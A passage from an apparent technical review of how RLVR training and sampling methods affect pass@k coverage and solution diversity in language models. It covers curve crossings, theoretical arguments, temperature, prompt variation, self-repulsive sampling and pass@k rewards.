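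A few such problems can reverse the order of two curves because pass@k is sensitive to small success rates. At k = 256, a problem with a success rate of 0.01 has a pass@k of 0.92, while one with a rate of 0.0001 has only 0.025. Suppose two problems both start at 0.01, and training raises one to 0.05 and lowers the other to 0.0001. Average pass@1 rises from 0.01 to 0.025, but average pass@256 falls from 0.92 to 0.51. The first problem was already likely to be solved within 256 samples, so its improvement adds little to the average pass@256.

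Yang found that problems of equal difficulty do diverge like this. The base model solved two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. If the unsolved problem's success rate had stayed at 14/128, the chance of 128 straight failures would have been less than one in a million.

One possible reason is that the wrong answers to the two problems were distributed differently. Yang's formula for an idealised form of RLVR combines a reward for correct answers with a general sharpening that favours answers that are already common, whether right or wrong. As a simple case, suppose training squares every answer's probability, multiplies the correct answer's by 5, and rescales them all to sum to 1. A success rate of 0.1 then falls to 0.06 if all the wrong samples give the same answer, but rises to 0.85 if they are spread evenly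 over 90 answers.

The lost problems fit this pattern. Over half of the trained models' samples on them gave the same wrong answer, compared with about a third on similarly hard problems that the models could still solve. In half the cases, that answer was also the base model's most common wrong answer. More than 99% of the samples finished normally, and Yang found no correct answers that the verifier had missed, so neither the token limit nor verifier errors explain these failures.

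Giving ProRL the beginning of a correct solution rarely helped it solve problems it had lost. Yang tested this on several of those problems, using solutions by the base model. ProRL never succeeded when given the first 128 tokens. It succeeded 2.3% of the time with 2,048 tokens and 17.2% of the time with 4,096, which was nearly the whole solution. In some solutions to lost problems, the model worked out the step needed for the correct answer, then expressed doubt about it and returned to the usual wrong answer.

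Some of the 33 losses are probably chance. The base model solved 27 problems exactly once in 128 attempts, and ProRL failed every attempt on 44% of them. But a model with a true success rate of 1/128 on a problem will fail all 128 attempts 37% of the time, so the base model would fail many of these problems in a second run. It would also solve others that it missed the first time, so chance doesn't explain the net loss. The crossing disappeared when Yang removed the 33 lost problems, but remained when Yang removed other problems of similar difficulty instead. The second result is more informative, because removing every loss leaves only gains at k = 128, so the crossing had to disappear there.

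### Whether the late loss is a loss of diversity

On the lost problems, the trained models' samples are more alike because most of them repeat one mistake, but this doesn't show that a general loss of diversity causes the crossing. When Yang trained four models with GRPO, the average number of different final answers per problem in 256 samples fell from 18.2 to about 4. Each problem has one correct final answer, so nearly all the answers that disappeared were wrong. Coverage doesn't change when a model stops making a mistake on a problem it can solve anyway.

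To test the role of randomness more directly, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was about as random, token by token, as the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but was still below the base model's at large k. If the trained model is very likely to produce one flawed argument, varying the wording won't necessarily produce a different argument.

Coverage can also rise while correct solutions become more alike. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues described earlier, RLVR raised pass@32 but reduced the number of approaches among correct solutions. A coverage curve does not show this drop in the kind of diversity that distinct@k measures.

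### Training runs that fall behind and runs that stay ahead

Public models differ in starting point, training data and training length. To remove these differences, Yang trained five models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO with different settings, and the fifth used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce reference solutions. Yang tested them on 3,000 new problems with 256 samples each, then drew 4,096 fresh samples on the 700 problems that at least one model had rarely or never solved.

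All four GRPO models fell behind the base model between k = 178 and k = 234. They stayed behind up to k = 4,096, where they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems. The fine-tuned model solved more problems than the base model at every k, with 24 more at k = 4,096.

The GRPO models' losses are small compared with their gains. One GRPO model led by 23 points at k = 1 and trailed by 0.6 points at k = 4,096. It was the only one of the four GRPO models to meet the criterion for a crossing, but at k = 4,096 the band includes zero for all four. The fine-tuned model's lead is better established, with a band from 0.2 to 1.4 points. Forecasts from the first 256 samples had the wrong sign for two of the five models, including the fine-tuned one, so a claim about k = 4,096 needs thousands of samples on the hard problems.

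*AuxSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports another RLVR model that stayed clearly ahead of its starting model. The 27-billion-parameter model was trained to turn descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications, which state exactly what a correct program must do. The starting model had already been fine-tuned on examples. Within 256 samples, the RLVR model solved 96.3% of 300 test problems, compared with 85.7% for the starting model. The RLVR model needed only eight samples to reach 88.2%. There were 33 problems that only the RLVR model solved and one that only the starting model solved.

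By the standard of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), these results show a real expansion, because problems that were unsolved before training became solvable with the same number of samples. But the starting model's coverage still rose by 2.7 points between k = 128 and k = 256, and the gap between the models narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 points, so the curves could still meet at a much larger k. Some successes on both sides may also be false, because the verifier included language-model judges, and experts who reviewed 100 accepted specifications confirmed 90. Even so, a balance of 33 to 1 is far from the pattern Yue and colleagues describe.

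ProRL, the usual example of prolonged RLVR, trains on several kinds of task. Wang and colleagues cite its developers' finding that such training makes the most new problems solvable where the starting model is weak. Yet ProRL-1.5B is one of the two models whose coverage curves clearly crossed the base model's on Yang's competition problems. Both results can be true because the base model already solved 60% of those problems with a single sample, so training had fewer problems to add and more to lose than on an unfamiliar task.

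### The no-free-lunch argument

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that a late loss is the price of a gain at k = 1. The argument treats a model as a mixture of fixed strategies that it uses on every problem. If w_j is the probability of choosing strategy j, and q_xj is the chance that this strategy solves problem x, the success rate on the problem is

p_x = Σ_j w_j q_xj.

Let f_j be strategy j's average success over all problems. Training multiplies each w_j by e^(τf_j), where τ measures the amount of training, and then rescales the weights so they sum to 1. This shifts weight from strategies with low average success to those with high average success.

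For example, suppose 70% of a benchmark's problems require algebra, the rest require geometry, and the right strategy always works. Before training, the model uses algebra 60% of the time. Training raises this to 75%, because algebra solves more problems.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.998 |
| After training | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.983 |

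The trained model has higher coverage at first but falls behind from k = 3. Its success rate on the geometry problems has dropped from 0.40 to 0.25, and those problems account for almost all failures at larger k.

Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, any change in the weights that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. Liu also proves that if, in addition, the hardest problems depend entirely on strategies with below-average success, the trained model must fall behind at some large enough k. Without this second assumption, the success rate can fall on some problems and the curves may still not cross.

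The first assumption requires more than each strategy being the best one for some problem. Liu gives an example with three strategies and three problems where each strategy is the best on one problem. The third strategy is also nearly as good as the best strategy on the other two, so moving all the weight to it helps on some problems and hurts on none.

A more serious limitation is that the chances q_xj never change, so training can change how often the model uses a strategy but not how well it carries it out. Liu's conclusion that "Reinforcement cannot widen the reasoning frontier" depends on this assumption. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang and colleagues describe how better execution can make new problems solvable. In their five-step example from earlier, raising the success rate on each step from 0.3 to 0.7 lifts pass@128 from 0.27 to almost 1. They trained models only on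 single operations in four artificial algebra systems and tested them on problems that needed two to five operations. Success on these problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps (0.69 to 0.96).

The AuxSpec result doesn't contradict Liu's theorem, because the theorem guarantees a loss only at some sufficiently large k, which could be far above 256. Such a theorem can explain a crossing that researchers observe, but users can't rely on it to predict whether one will occur within a realistic number of samples.

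Liu also proves a limit on how many times the coverage curves can cross. The share of problems at or below a given success rate can differ before and after training. The curves can cross at most as many times as this difference changes sign as the success rate rises. If it changes sign more than once, the curves may cross again, so a base model that leads at k = 256 will not necessarily lead at k = 10,000.

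### Rare correct answers in small training groups

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, proposes a different cause. GRPO samples a small group of answers to each training problem, often eight, and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If all eight are wrong, they have the same score and the problem contributes almost nothing to the update. With a success rate of 0.01, all eight are wrong in 92% of groups, and with a rate of 0.1, this happens in 43%. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same network and can make the rare correct answer even less likely. Zhou therefore expects the losses to fall mainly on problems that the base model rarely solves.

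In Zhou's model, training that took every possible answer into account would raise the success rate on any problem where that rate is above zero. The loss of coverage would then come from training on small samples of answers, not from the reward itself.

Zhou's experiments support this only weakly. Zhou reports an average of 654 lost problems among the rarely solved ones but only 201 among all problems, which is impossible because the first group is a subset of the second. Results from other researchers are mixed. Yue and colleagues found that raising the group size from 8 to 32 slightly improved coverage at k = 128, as Zhou predicts, though they stopped that run early. In Yang's controlled runs, groups of 4, 8 and 16 all led to a loss near k = 200. However, even with groups of 16, a correct answer with a success rate of 0.01 is missing from about 85% of groups, so this comparison is a weak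 test of the idea.

DeepScaleR never trained on the 1,060 competition problems, so its losses on them must also have a less direct cause. Missing a rare correct answer during training can affect its results on these problems only by changing how the model approaches similar problems.

Zhou's account may help explain why the AuxSpec model did so well. Wang and colleagues gave partial rewards, for example to specifications that compiled but failed a test. In 37% of the specification-writing groups, no answer passed every check, but the partial rewards still differed in 88% of those groups, so the model could learn from them. Zhou instead suggests keeping the model close to its base version on problems where eight base samples contain no success. Other methods reward pass@k directly.

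### What follows from a crossing

If the curves really cross, the trained model must have a lower success rate than the base model on at least some problems. Someone with a reliable verifier and enough compute to sample past the crossing should use the base model. This advice applies only to the benchmark, token limit and temperature used to measure the curves. It doesn't apply to someone who has to choose an answer by majority vote, because the base model may do worse under voting even if it has higher coverage.

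Part of the base model's lead may also come from correct answers reached by luck. Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved and found valid reasoning for most of those problems. But Wen and colleagues found that the crossing on AIME disappeared when a judge also checked the reasoning.

A crossing does not show that the trained model cannot solve the problems it lost, since 128 failed samples are still consistent with a success rate of about 0.02. Yang drew 4,352 samples on each of 22 problems that ProRL had lost in an earlier test. Thirteen still had no successes, which puts their success rates below about 0.0007. It is fair to say that the model has practically lost the solutions to those thirteen, but it could still solve the other nine.

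A crossing also does not show that the trained model's correct solutions are less varied. Researchers need to compare the solutions themselves to support that claim. d'Aliberti and colleagues did this, and their finding does not depend on the coverage curves having crossed.

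## Methods that make samples differ, and their effect on coverage

If coverage tracks useful diversity, making a model's samples differ more should raise coverage even when single samples are no more accurate. Researchers have tried this during both sampling and training. These experiments test the link between diversity and coverage more directly than comparisons between existing models, which differ in many ways at once. But a fair test also needs pass@1 and a separate measure of diversity, and not all of these experiments report both.

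### One sample from each source

Suppose k sources, such as different prompts or models, solve a problem with success rates p_1 to p_k. One sample from each source gives

coverage = 1 − ∏(1 − p_j).

The natural comparison is with k samples that each come from a source picked at random. Each of these succeeds with the average rate p̄, so their coverage is 1 − (1 − p̄)^k. Single-sample accuracy is the same in both cases. The product of k non-negative numbers never exceeds the kth power of their average, so

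∏(1 − p_j) ≤ (1 − p̄)^k.

The designed set therefore has at least as much coverage as the random draws, and strictly more unless all the sources have the same success rate. This holds for every problem, so it also holds for the benchmark average.

In the benchmark with two approaches, one algebra sample and one geometry sample together solve every problem, while two random draws have a coverage of 0.75. Taking one sample from each of two sources, instead of two random draws, raises coverage on a problem by (p_1 − p_2)²/4, where p_1 and p_2 are the sources' success rates. The gain is 0.25 in this benchmark, where the rates are 1 and 0, but only 0.01 when they are 0.5 and 0.3.

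Helcig and Jaggi (2026), in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, prove that if each sample keeps its success rate, making k samples depend on one another can raise the chance that at least one solves a given problem by at most (1 − 1/k)^k over independent sampling. This limit is 0.25 for two samples and 0.35 for ten, so a method that gains more must have changed the success rates.

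A set of samples designed to differ can still have lower coverage than repeated samples from its best source. If two sources have success rates of 0.5 and 0.1, one sample from each gives a coverage of 0.55, while two from the better source give 0.75. This happened with the coding agents that Magnuson and colleagues paired.

### Temperature

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to make samples differ. Chen and colleagues found that a Codex model with 679 million parameters had its best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8. They attribute this to the greater diversity of samples at higher temperatures. But samples drawn at a fixed temperature are independent on each problem, so temperature can affect coverage only by changing the success rate on each problem.

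Suppose a higher temperature lowers the success rate on an easy problem from 0.9 to 0.7 and raises it on a hard one from 0.001 to 0.02. Average pass@1 falls from 0.45 to 0.36, but average pass@100 rises from 0.55 to 0.93, because a hundred samples will almost certainly include a correct answer to the easy problem at either temperature.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how the success rate on individual questions depends on temperature. They tested four models on programming, mathematics and questions about what people believe, usually with 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. At temperature 0 a model always gives the same answer, so its success rate is either 0 or 1. On almost every question, the rate either started at 1 and fell as the temperature rose, or started at 0, rose to a single peak and then fell.

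Different questions are answered best at different temperatures, so a set of samples can be designed to include several temperatures. Orly and colleagues worked out the best way to divide k samples among temperatures. This division beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but much of the advantage disappeared when they chose the best single temperature for each k. Spreading the samples evenly over the whole range did a little worse than careful tuning, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who can't tune.

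Using separate temperatures gains little because a wide range of temperatures works for most questions. On a hard question, k samples at a temperature with half the peak success rate are about as good as k/2 samples at the best temperature. Two questions therefore usually benefit from separate temperatures only if no single temperature gives both at least half their peak rate. The range of such shared temperatures is narrower for harder questions, but it shrinks only logarithmically with the number of samples a question needs.

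More variety can also reduce coverage. Helcig and Jaggi varied the temperature of LLaDA-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, with ten samples per problem. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which starts with a fully masked answer and fills it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. In the table, disagreement is the chance that two samples give different final answers.

| Temperature | Disagreement | pass@1 | pass@10 |
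|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15.0% | 53.4% | 63.2% |
| 1.5 | 34.9% | 52.0% | 73.1% |
| 2.0 | 50.6% | 47.8% | 79.9% |
| 2.5 | 64.3% | 41.3% | 81.3% |
| 3.0 | 88.9% | 16.7% | 62.8% |

Coverage rises by 18 points up to a temperature of 2.5, even though pass@1 falls by 12 points. At 3.0 the answers vary most, but coverage is slightly lower than at 0.6 because so few of them are correct.

Coverage also depends on where the randomness is added. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) varied only the first token of the model's reasoning and compared this with temperatures of 1.3 and 1.6. Varying the first token gave higher coverage, especially between k = 8 and k = 32, and largely preserved pass@1. Raising the temperature generally lowered pass@1 noticeably and only occasionally matched that coverage at k = 64. A different first token can lead to a different approach, while a high temperature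 also adds errors to every later step.

### Varied prompts and mixed models

*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the prompt for each sample. An earlier version of the paper, *Diversified Sampling Improves Scaling LLM inference* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested three additions to programming prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo: a role such as "mentor" or "innovator", an instruction about coding style, and a random passage from Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". The similarity measure in the table is based on the words the programs share.

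| Addition to the prompt | pass@10 | Similarity between programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0.47 |
| Role | 31.5% | 0.43 |
| Instruction | 30.5% | 0.35 |
| "Jabberwocky" | 31.0% | 0.43 |

These results almost certainly come from the paper's sample of 200 problems from APPS, a programming benchmark, although the paper labels them as HumanEval. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 200 but not out of HumanEval's 164, and the rise from 20.5% to 31.5% matches the 53.7% relative gain the paper reports for APPS.

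All three additions raised coverage by about the same amount, although the instructions made the programs much less similar to one another than the other two additions did. The additions may have made individual samples more accurate as well as increasing variety, but the table doesn't include the pass@1 scores needed to check. The poem is the best evidence that variety itself raised coverage, because it is unlikely to contain useful programming advice.

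Using a different altered prompt for each sample could help for the same reason that writing a new plan for each sample does. If one randomly altered prompt, used for all k samples, gives about the same coverage as the original, then a new one for each sample gives at least as much. This doesn't hold if the alterations make the prompts worse, and the 2026 version describes a trade-off between diversity and fidelity. It also notes that diversity may disappear under majority voting.

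Wang and colleagues also had a model suggest ideas for solving each problem and put one idea in each prompt. With ten samples, this raised coverage by 13.5% to 15.5% in relative terms on reasoning, mathematics and programming. In some versions, the ideas came from other models such as GPT-4o mini, so part of the gain could come from better advice rather than greater variety.

Sampling from several models gives a designed set without changing any prompts. d'Aliberti and colleagues tried all 21 pairs of the seven hosted models they had tested on ModeBench, taking four answers from each model. Every pair found 0.12 to 0.27 more distinct correct solutions per problem than the average of its two members when each gave eight answers, but only ten pairs did better than both members. Coverage could hardly have risen, because each model already solved nearly every problem within eight samples.

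### Self-repulsive sampling

Helcig and Jaggi's Self-Repulsion makes the samples depend on one another during generation. LLaDA fills in ten answers in parallel. Before choosing a token for one answer, the method lowers each token's score according to how many of the other answers already have that token in the same position. Within each step, it processes the answers one at a time, so the penalty on later answers also reflects the tokens just chosen for earlier ones. The answers can therefore differ even at temperature 0, where ten ordinary samples would be identical.

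The next table compares ordinary sampling with Self-Repulsion at a temperature of 0.6. LLaDA can fill in the answer as a single block or in successive blocks of 32 tokens.

| Benchmark and method | Disagreement | pass@1 | pass@10 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one block, ordinary | 20.4% | 54.5% | 67.0% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K, one block, Self-Repulsion | 49.7% | 53.9% | 87.8% | 71.5% |
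| GSM8K, blocks of 32, ordinary | 27.1% | 70.0% | 89.7% | 77.1% |
| GSM8K, blocks of 32, Self-Repulsion | 35.5% | 68.2% | 93.5% | 79.1% |
| MATH, blocks of 32, ordinary | 62.0% | 30.0% | 56.8% | 40.1% |
| MATH, blocks of 32, Self-Repulsion | 68.8% | 27.7% | 59.9% | 40.0% |

The first two rows come close to the ideal test. Pass@1 is nearly the same in both, while disagreement more than doubles and coverage rises by 21 points. However, ordinary sampling works poorly with one block, and just switching it to blocks of 32 gives higher coverage than Self-Repulsion achieves with one block.

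Disagreement alone does not explain Self-Repulsion's gain in coverage. In the runs behind the temperature table, Self-Repulsion reached 86.8% coverage with 46.6% disagreement, while a temperature of 2.0 reached 79.9% with slightly more disagreement. The difference was in pass@1, which Self-Repulsion kept at 56.2%, compared with 47.8% at a temperature of 2.0. Basing the penalty on each answer's own predictions instead of the other answers gave results close to those from raising the temperature.

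The gains were largest on problems that ordinary sampling never solved. On GSM8K with blocks of 32 samples, Self-Repulsion's coverage on the 61 such problems was 54%. Coverage did not change on problems where ordinary sampling had a success rate above 0.35. Ordinary sampling would also solve some of the 61 problems on another try, but probably not many. Going from 20 to 32 samples raised its coverage only from 89.8% to 90.9%, or about a tenth of the problems still unsolved at 20 samples.

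These gains came mainly from changes in the success rates, not from samples being more likely to succeed when others failed. Helcig and Jaggi calculated how much coverage would have changed if samples with the new success rates had been independent. The actual gains were only 2% to 16% larger than the calculated ones. On GSM8K with blocks of 32, the share of problems that no sample solved fell from 13% to 7%, and the share that all ten solved fell from 56% to 41%. Self-Repulsion therefore made success rates more even across problems, which reduces shared difficulty.

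In some of the MATH results, answers became more varied but coverage did not rise. A version of the penalty based on the other answers' predicted tokens raised disagreement to 75.1%, but coverage fell to 55.4%, below that of ordinary sampling. ODD, a competing method that pushes samples apart in feature space, reached 68% to 71% disagreement at its two settings, with coverage of about 54%. Pass@1 fell below 25% in each case. All of these experiments used LLaDA models, so the method may work differently on other models.

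### Training on varied solutions

Training can make a model's ordinary independent samples differ more. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) have a model write five solutions, one after another, to each problem. Each prompt after the first includes the earlier solutions and asks for a different one. Without checking whether the solutions are correct, they then fine-tune the model to produce each of the five from the problem alone.

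The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct before and after this training. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions of HumanEval and MBPP with more tests, and DS-1000 contains data-science problems. Structural diversity is the average edit distance between the syntax trees of passing programs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | pass@1 | pass@100 | Structural diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7% → 73.5% | 85.1% → 96.0% | 0.07 → 0.26 |
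| MBPP+ | 66.5% → 64.8% | 74.9% → 87.4% | 0.05 → 0.29 |
| DS-1000 | 35.7% → 29.3% | 50.7% → 63.2% | 0.06 → 0.31 |

A control model was trained on five solutions written independently of one another. Its pass@100 changed by +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 points, and its structural diversity hardly changed. The gains therefore depend on showing the model its earlier solutions, not on the extra training. The gains also carried over to new problems, with pass@100 rising by 7 to 17 points when Fithian and colleagues trained on half of each benchmark and tested on the other half.

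Each model made 200 attempts per problem. The original model failed to solve 600 problems across the three benchmarks, and the trained model solved 244 of them. The trained model failed on 37 problems that the original had solved. The original might solve some of the 244 in another 200 attempts, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large imbalance.

Fithian and colleagues also tested whether a higher temperature could produce the same gains on HumanEval+. The original model's pass@100 peaked at 91.0% at a temperature of 2.6, where its structural diversity was 0.175. They conclude that temperature recovers some coverage but not structural diversity. In their results, however, the higher temperature closed about 54% of the gap to the trained model on both measures, so it seems to recover similar shares of each.

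The evidence linking diversity to coverage here is still indirect. Structural diversity is measured on problems with at least two passing programs, but most of the extra coverage comes from problems that the original model seldom or never solved. Among nine open-weight models, those with the lowest structural diversity gained the most from the training, which supports the link.

d'Aliberti and colleagues start from correct solutions instead, with their method of training equally on one stored example of each mode. They call it Re:Max when they add it to MaxRL, an RLVR method that gives more weight to rare successes, and Re:Dr when they add it to Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. On the easiest level of ModeBench, Re:Max raised the average pass@8 of Qwen2.5-0.5B by 90% relative to Dr. GRPO and nearly doubled the effective number of modes.

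Higher coverage and greater diversity seem to have partly separate causes. In one comparison, researchers trained on stored solutions, weighting the modes either equally or in proportion to how often the model had found each one. Equal weighting preserved more modes, but average correctness across the five domains was about the same.

Re:Dr also raised coverage over Dr. GRPO on ordinary mathematics benchmarks, where each problem has only one mode and the method has nothing to balance. On OlympiadBench, pass@32 was 62.8% for the base model, 54.6% after Dr. GRPO and 62.0% after Re:Dr. Average accuracy was also higher with Re:Dr (23.4%) than with Dr. GRPO (19.6%). Practising a correct answer again can evidently help even when it adds no alternative solution.

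Changing the temperature did not restore the modes that ordinary RLVR had lost. For a model trained with Dr. GRPO on graph colouring, PCMD stayed at or below 0.021 at every temperature from 0.5 to 2.0. With Re:Dr, PCMD was 0.56 at a temperature of 1.

### Rewarding pass@k

Ordinary RLVR rewards each correct sample, which trains the model for pass@1. Some methods instead reward a group of k samples if at least one is correct. The effect of this change follows from the same derivative that links pass@k to Cover@τ:

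d/dp [1 − (1 − p)^k] = k(1 − p)^(k−1).

If p is the chance that a single sample is correct, a pass@k reward gives an improvement in p a weight of k(1 − p)^(k−1). Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, point out that (1 − p)^(k−1) is the chance that the other k − 1 samples all fail. An extra success changes the result only in that case. For k = 8, the weight is 7.5 at p = 0.01, 3.8 at p = 0.1 and 0.06 at p = 0.5. For pass@1, it is always 1.

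A model learns little from a problem it almost never solves, so the hardest problems do not necessarily dominate training. A standard RLVR update compares correct samples with wrong ones and weights each problem by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a sample is correct. Multiplying this by the pass@k weight gives kp(1 − p)^k, which is zero at p = 0 and peaks at p = 1/(k + 1), or about 0.11 for k = 8.

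Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@k is a useful diagnostic but a poor training objective. On any one problem, the pass@k gradient points in the same direction as the pass@1 gradient, so it does not lead the model to look for new kinds of solution. The model gets no signal if every sample fails, and it stops improving when nearly every sample succeeds because the weight on the gradient is then close to zero.

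Pass@k training gets no signal when every sample fails, but pass@1 training has the same limitation. The small weight that pass@k training gives easy problems is harmless if users always draw k samples, but not if they need the first answer to be right. Yu also claims that the pass@1 and pass@k gradients point in the same direction after averaging over problems, which is not true in general.

Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* why average pass@1 and average pass@k can move in opposite directions. The same network is used for all problems, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard problem from 0.10 to 0.11 and lowers it on an easy one from 0.90 to 0.88. Average pass@1 falls by 0.5 percentage points, but average pass@8 rises by 1.8 because eight samples still almost always solve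 the easy problem.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with a pass@8 reward raised pass@8 on 500 held-out MATH problems by an average of 1.65 points across five separate runs, but lowered pass@1 by 2.40. The average pass@1 and pass@8 gradients pointed in slightly similar directions at the start of training and in conflicting directions at all four later checkpoints. Barakat and colleagues proved that such a conflict can occur only if improving the model on some problems tends to lower its average pass@1. When the model also rarely solves those problems, a larger k makes the conflict more likely.

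The trained model is worse at k = 1 and better at k = 8, the reverse of the usual RLVR crossover. This doesn't show that the model's correct solutions became more varied, because a pass@k reward, like a pass@1 reward, treats all correct solutions alike.

### Repeated sampling against code evolution

Code-evolution systems use a language model to improve programs over many rounds, prompting it with earlier programs chosen for both quality and variety. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares one such system, ShinkaEvolve, with plain repeated sampling on nine problems of finding the best possible mathematical bound. It also tests a simple sequential method that prompts the model with a random selection of its earlier working programs. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem.

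Plain sampling matched ShinkaEvolve on two problems, beat it on two and did worse on five. The sequential method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. The score is the best bound any program finds, so one good program is enough, as with coverage. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck could have helped or hurt its results. They suggest that building on earlier programs should help most when a first attempt rarely reaches a known construction.

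The wording of the task had a large effect. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve found the best earlier bound in all three runs when the prompt contained expert hints, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, all three methods had reached a bound of 0.3521, where lower is better. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to allow a wider class of functions, all three reached 0.3482.
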